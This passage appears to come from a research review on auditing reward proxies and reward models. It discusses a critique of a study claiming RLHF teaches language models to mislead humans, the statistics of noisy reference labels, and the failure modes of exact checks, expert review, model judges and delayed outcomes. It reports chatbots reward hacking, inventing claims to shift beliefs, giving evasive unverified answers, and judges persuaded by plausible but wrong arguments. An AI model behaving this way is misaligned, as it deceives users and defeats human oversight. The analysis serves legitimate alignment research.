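Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training code produced much of this effect. In the story experiments, the reward model never received the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The chatbot received only the first few hundred tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A chatbot that can't find the right answer can still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained chatbot gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

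They then gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the chatbot reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

This is strong evidence that the original set-up prevented the chatbot from learning to answer correctly, but weaker evidence about what causes misleading answers. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their control doesn't support this. When they withheld the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original fall was only about two points, so its disappearance is weak evidence. A rising reward with flat accuracy would still fit the pattern that Wen, Zhong and colleagues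 reported. Only a new human study could show whether those answers misled people, and Chandna and colleagues didn't run one.

They also reran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most problems fit within these limits, and reviewers could run the programs, so the programming result is probably the most reliable of the three.

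Wen, Zhong and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because reviewers in a hurry can't check a long text either. That is true of many reviewers, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the chatbot, since a developer would have good reason to show it.

The answer depends on whether training offers an easier way to win approval than being right. It didn't with the full story, but it might on questions that are too hard for the chatbot, which are also the hardest for reviewers to check. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which the reward depended only on how far a chatbot shifted a receiver's beliefs. After 100 training steps against a stubborn receiver, the chatbot went from inventing about one claim per game to inventing more than six. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share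 of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, while evasive, empty and unverified claims became more common on a marketplace test. Neither result establishes how large the effect is when developers train a chatbot with adequate information.

Fluri also co-wrote a broader criticism, *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that many studies of deception and sycophancy draw strong conclusions from ambiguous concepts and fragile experiments.

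### A noisy reference looks like a shared error

When reviewers wrongly approve the same outputs that the proxy scores too highly, an audit makes the proxy look more accurate than it is. A reference whose mistakes are unrelated to the proxy's can make the proxy look less accurate than it is, as Afrin and Shihab show for audits of several evaluators.

Let eⱼ be evaluator j's error. The auditor doesn't know the true value V and uses a reference score V + η instead, where η is the reference's own error. Subtracting the reference from the evaluator's score gives eⱼ − η. If η has variance τ² and is independent of the evaluators' errors, then for any two evaluators

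Cov(eᵢ − η, eⱼ − η) = Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) + τ²

When the reference is wrong about an output, the auditor subtracts the same mistake from every evaluator's score, so the evaluators appear to share an error. The mistake doesn't change how much the evaluators disagree with each other, because that comparison doesn't use the reference.

The four evaluators in the earlier example had errors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.2, which made them equivalent to 2.5 independent evaluators. A reference with τ² = 0.5 raises the apparent correlation to 0.47 and lowers the apparent number of independent evaluators to 1.7. The auditor might then replace a good group.

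Independent noise does less harm to an estimate of average overstatement. If η averages zero at every score, it cancels out over many labels and only makes the estimate less precise.

The remedy for the inflated covariance is a second reference with its own independent error. If ē is the error of the evaluators' average score, and η₁ and η₂ are the errors of the references, then

Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē)

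because every term that involves η₁ or η₂ is zero. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single reference gave estimates that rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as its noise increased. With two references, the estimate stayed at 0.62 throughout.

Independence is essential here. Suppose the evaluators share an error c, and the references make the same error to a lesser degree, b₁c and b₂c. The two-reference estimate then contains only

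(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) · Var(c)

of the shared error's variance. If both references are half as susceptible as the evaluators, three quarters of it disappears. If either is fully susceptible, all of it does, even if the other reference is perfect. Adding a gullible judge to an exact check therefore makes this estimate worse than using the check alone.

### How the remedy worked in practice

Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models as possible references, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

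These correlations are between the references' scores, not their errors. But if the errors were independent of each other and of the true value, the covariance of the scores would equal the variance of the true value, which can't be negative, so the negative correlation is hard to reconcile with those assumptions. The positive correlation is compatible with them but doesn't confirm them, since shared errors would also raise it.

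The references also weren't much better than the evaluators they were meant to check. On mathematics questions where at least one of eight answers was correct, the two references ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the ensemble under audit.

Afrin and Shihab also used the two-reference estimate to derive a guaranteed upper limit on the error of the selected answer. The limit adds a safety margin to the estimated variance to allow for the small sample. With 80 pairs of answers, the margin was about 0.61 and the median estimate 0.017, so the limit was too loose to be useful in any of the 855 cases they calculated. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about (0.61/0.017)² ≈ 1,300 times as many, or roughly 100,000 pairs. At an hour per label, that is about a century of full-time expert work for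 each reference.

Even this test used an exact check of the final answer as one of its references. That reference had no noise to remove, so the remedy remains untested on real tasks where both references are imperfect.

Having several people rate the same output is a cheaper way to get multiple references. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) use such ratings to forecast how optimising a proxy will change human-rated quality. As with evaluators, averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the raters share, so Choi and colleagues describe their reference as an aggregate of human ratings, not as the truth. They tested the forecasts only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, below the 0.19 that best-of-2 selection produces, so the results don't cover the top of the ranking.

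### Choosing a source of truth by how it fails

The best source of labels for an audit is one whose mistakes have a different origin from the proxy's.

**Exact checks** don't depend on how persuasive an output is. The full test sets exposed programs that had passed every test the reviewers wrote, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. These checks are now used in research too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra produced results on ten open problems, all with Lean certificates.

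An exact check can miss a gap between the statement it checks and the result someone wants. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an AI system's Lean-checked proof of a problem whose published wording was vague. Lean could verify the proof, but mathematicians had to decide whether it answered the intended question. A valid proof may also not be new. The solution to Erdős Problem #397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports on a project that screened 700 supposedly open Erdős problems with AI and had experts review the results. Of the 13 problems it counted as addressed, five had seemingly new solutions and eight had already been solved in the literature. If the true value is a new result, checking only validity would overrate those eight.

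**Expert review with more time or better tools** can catch errors that are visible but slow to find. Readers without a time limit had set the correct answers for the story questions, which revealed the errors that reviewers missed in three minutes. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, removed one item after an audit found a flaw in the preprint that supposedly solved it. More time helps less when the evidence is unavailable or when experts share the bias that the proxy learned.

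An auditor can test whether quick labels are good enough by giving a random sample of the approved outputs a much longer review. If this overturns 5% of approvals among ordinary outputs and 30% among top-scored ones, the quick labels miss more errors among the top-scored outputs. The auditor can also mix in top-scored outputs from a similar task with exact answers and count how many wrong ones the reviewers approve. That estimates f for optimised outputs if reviewers are about as easy to mislead on both tasks.

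**Stronger models** are good at catching plain human mistakes. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared a widely used set of human preference labels with the choices of eight highly rated reward models. For about a quarter of the labels, at most three of the eight models agreed with the human. Three people then relabelled a small sample. Of the cases where all eight models and the new labellers rejected the original label, 64% were clear mistakes. In one, a user had asked for alternatives to board games, and the original labeller preferred a reply that suggested board games.

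These were ordinary pairs, however, and the eight models included Starling and Eurus, two families whose reward models did badly on top-scored programs in the audit by Gui and colleagues. Model judges can also be persuaded to approve wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), such approvals accounted for at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 test conditions. Judges who heard only the case for an answer tended to accept a plausible argument, while those who heard no argument tried to work out the answer themselves and sometimes rejected a correct one.

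Better instructions help some judges but not others. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that interpret both images and text. Telling them to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13%. But conservative instructions improved one judge by 22.7 percentage points and made another slightly worse. Tuning a judge can also repeat the original problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that six rounds of refining a judge of code quality fitted it to a subset of ten cases instead of to human judgement in general.

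**Delayed outcomes**, such as whether a program crashes in use or a diagnosis proves correct, can expose errors that people missed at the time. Chance and other factors can make outcomes misleading too, but a persuasive answer can't easily influence those factors. Outcomes can arrive after developers have replaced the chatbot, and some harms never get traced back to the answer that caused them. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight, which is faster than waiting but makes the labels depend on the simulation. Outcomes also exist only for the outputs that people used. To find out whether top-scored answers do worse than others, developers have to show some users lower-ranked answers, chosen at random, and follow both groups.
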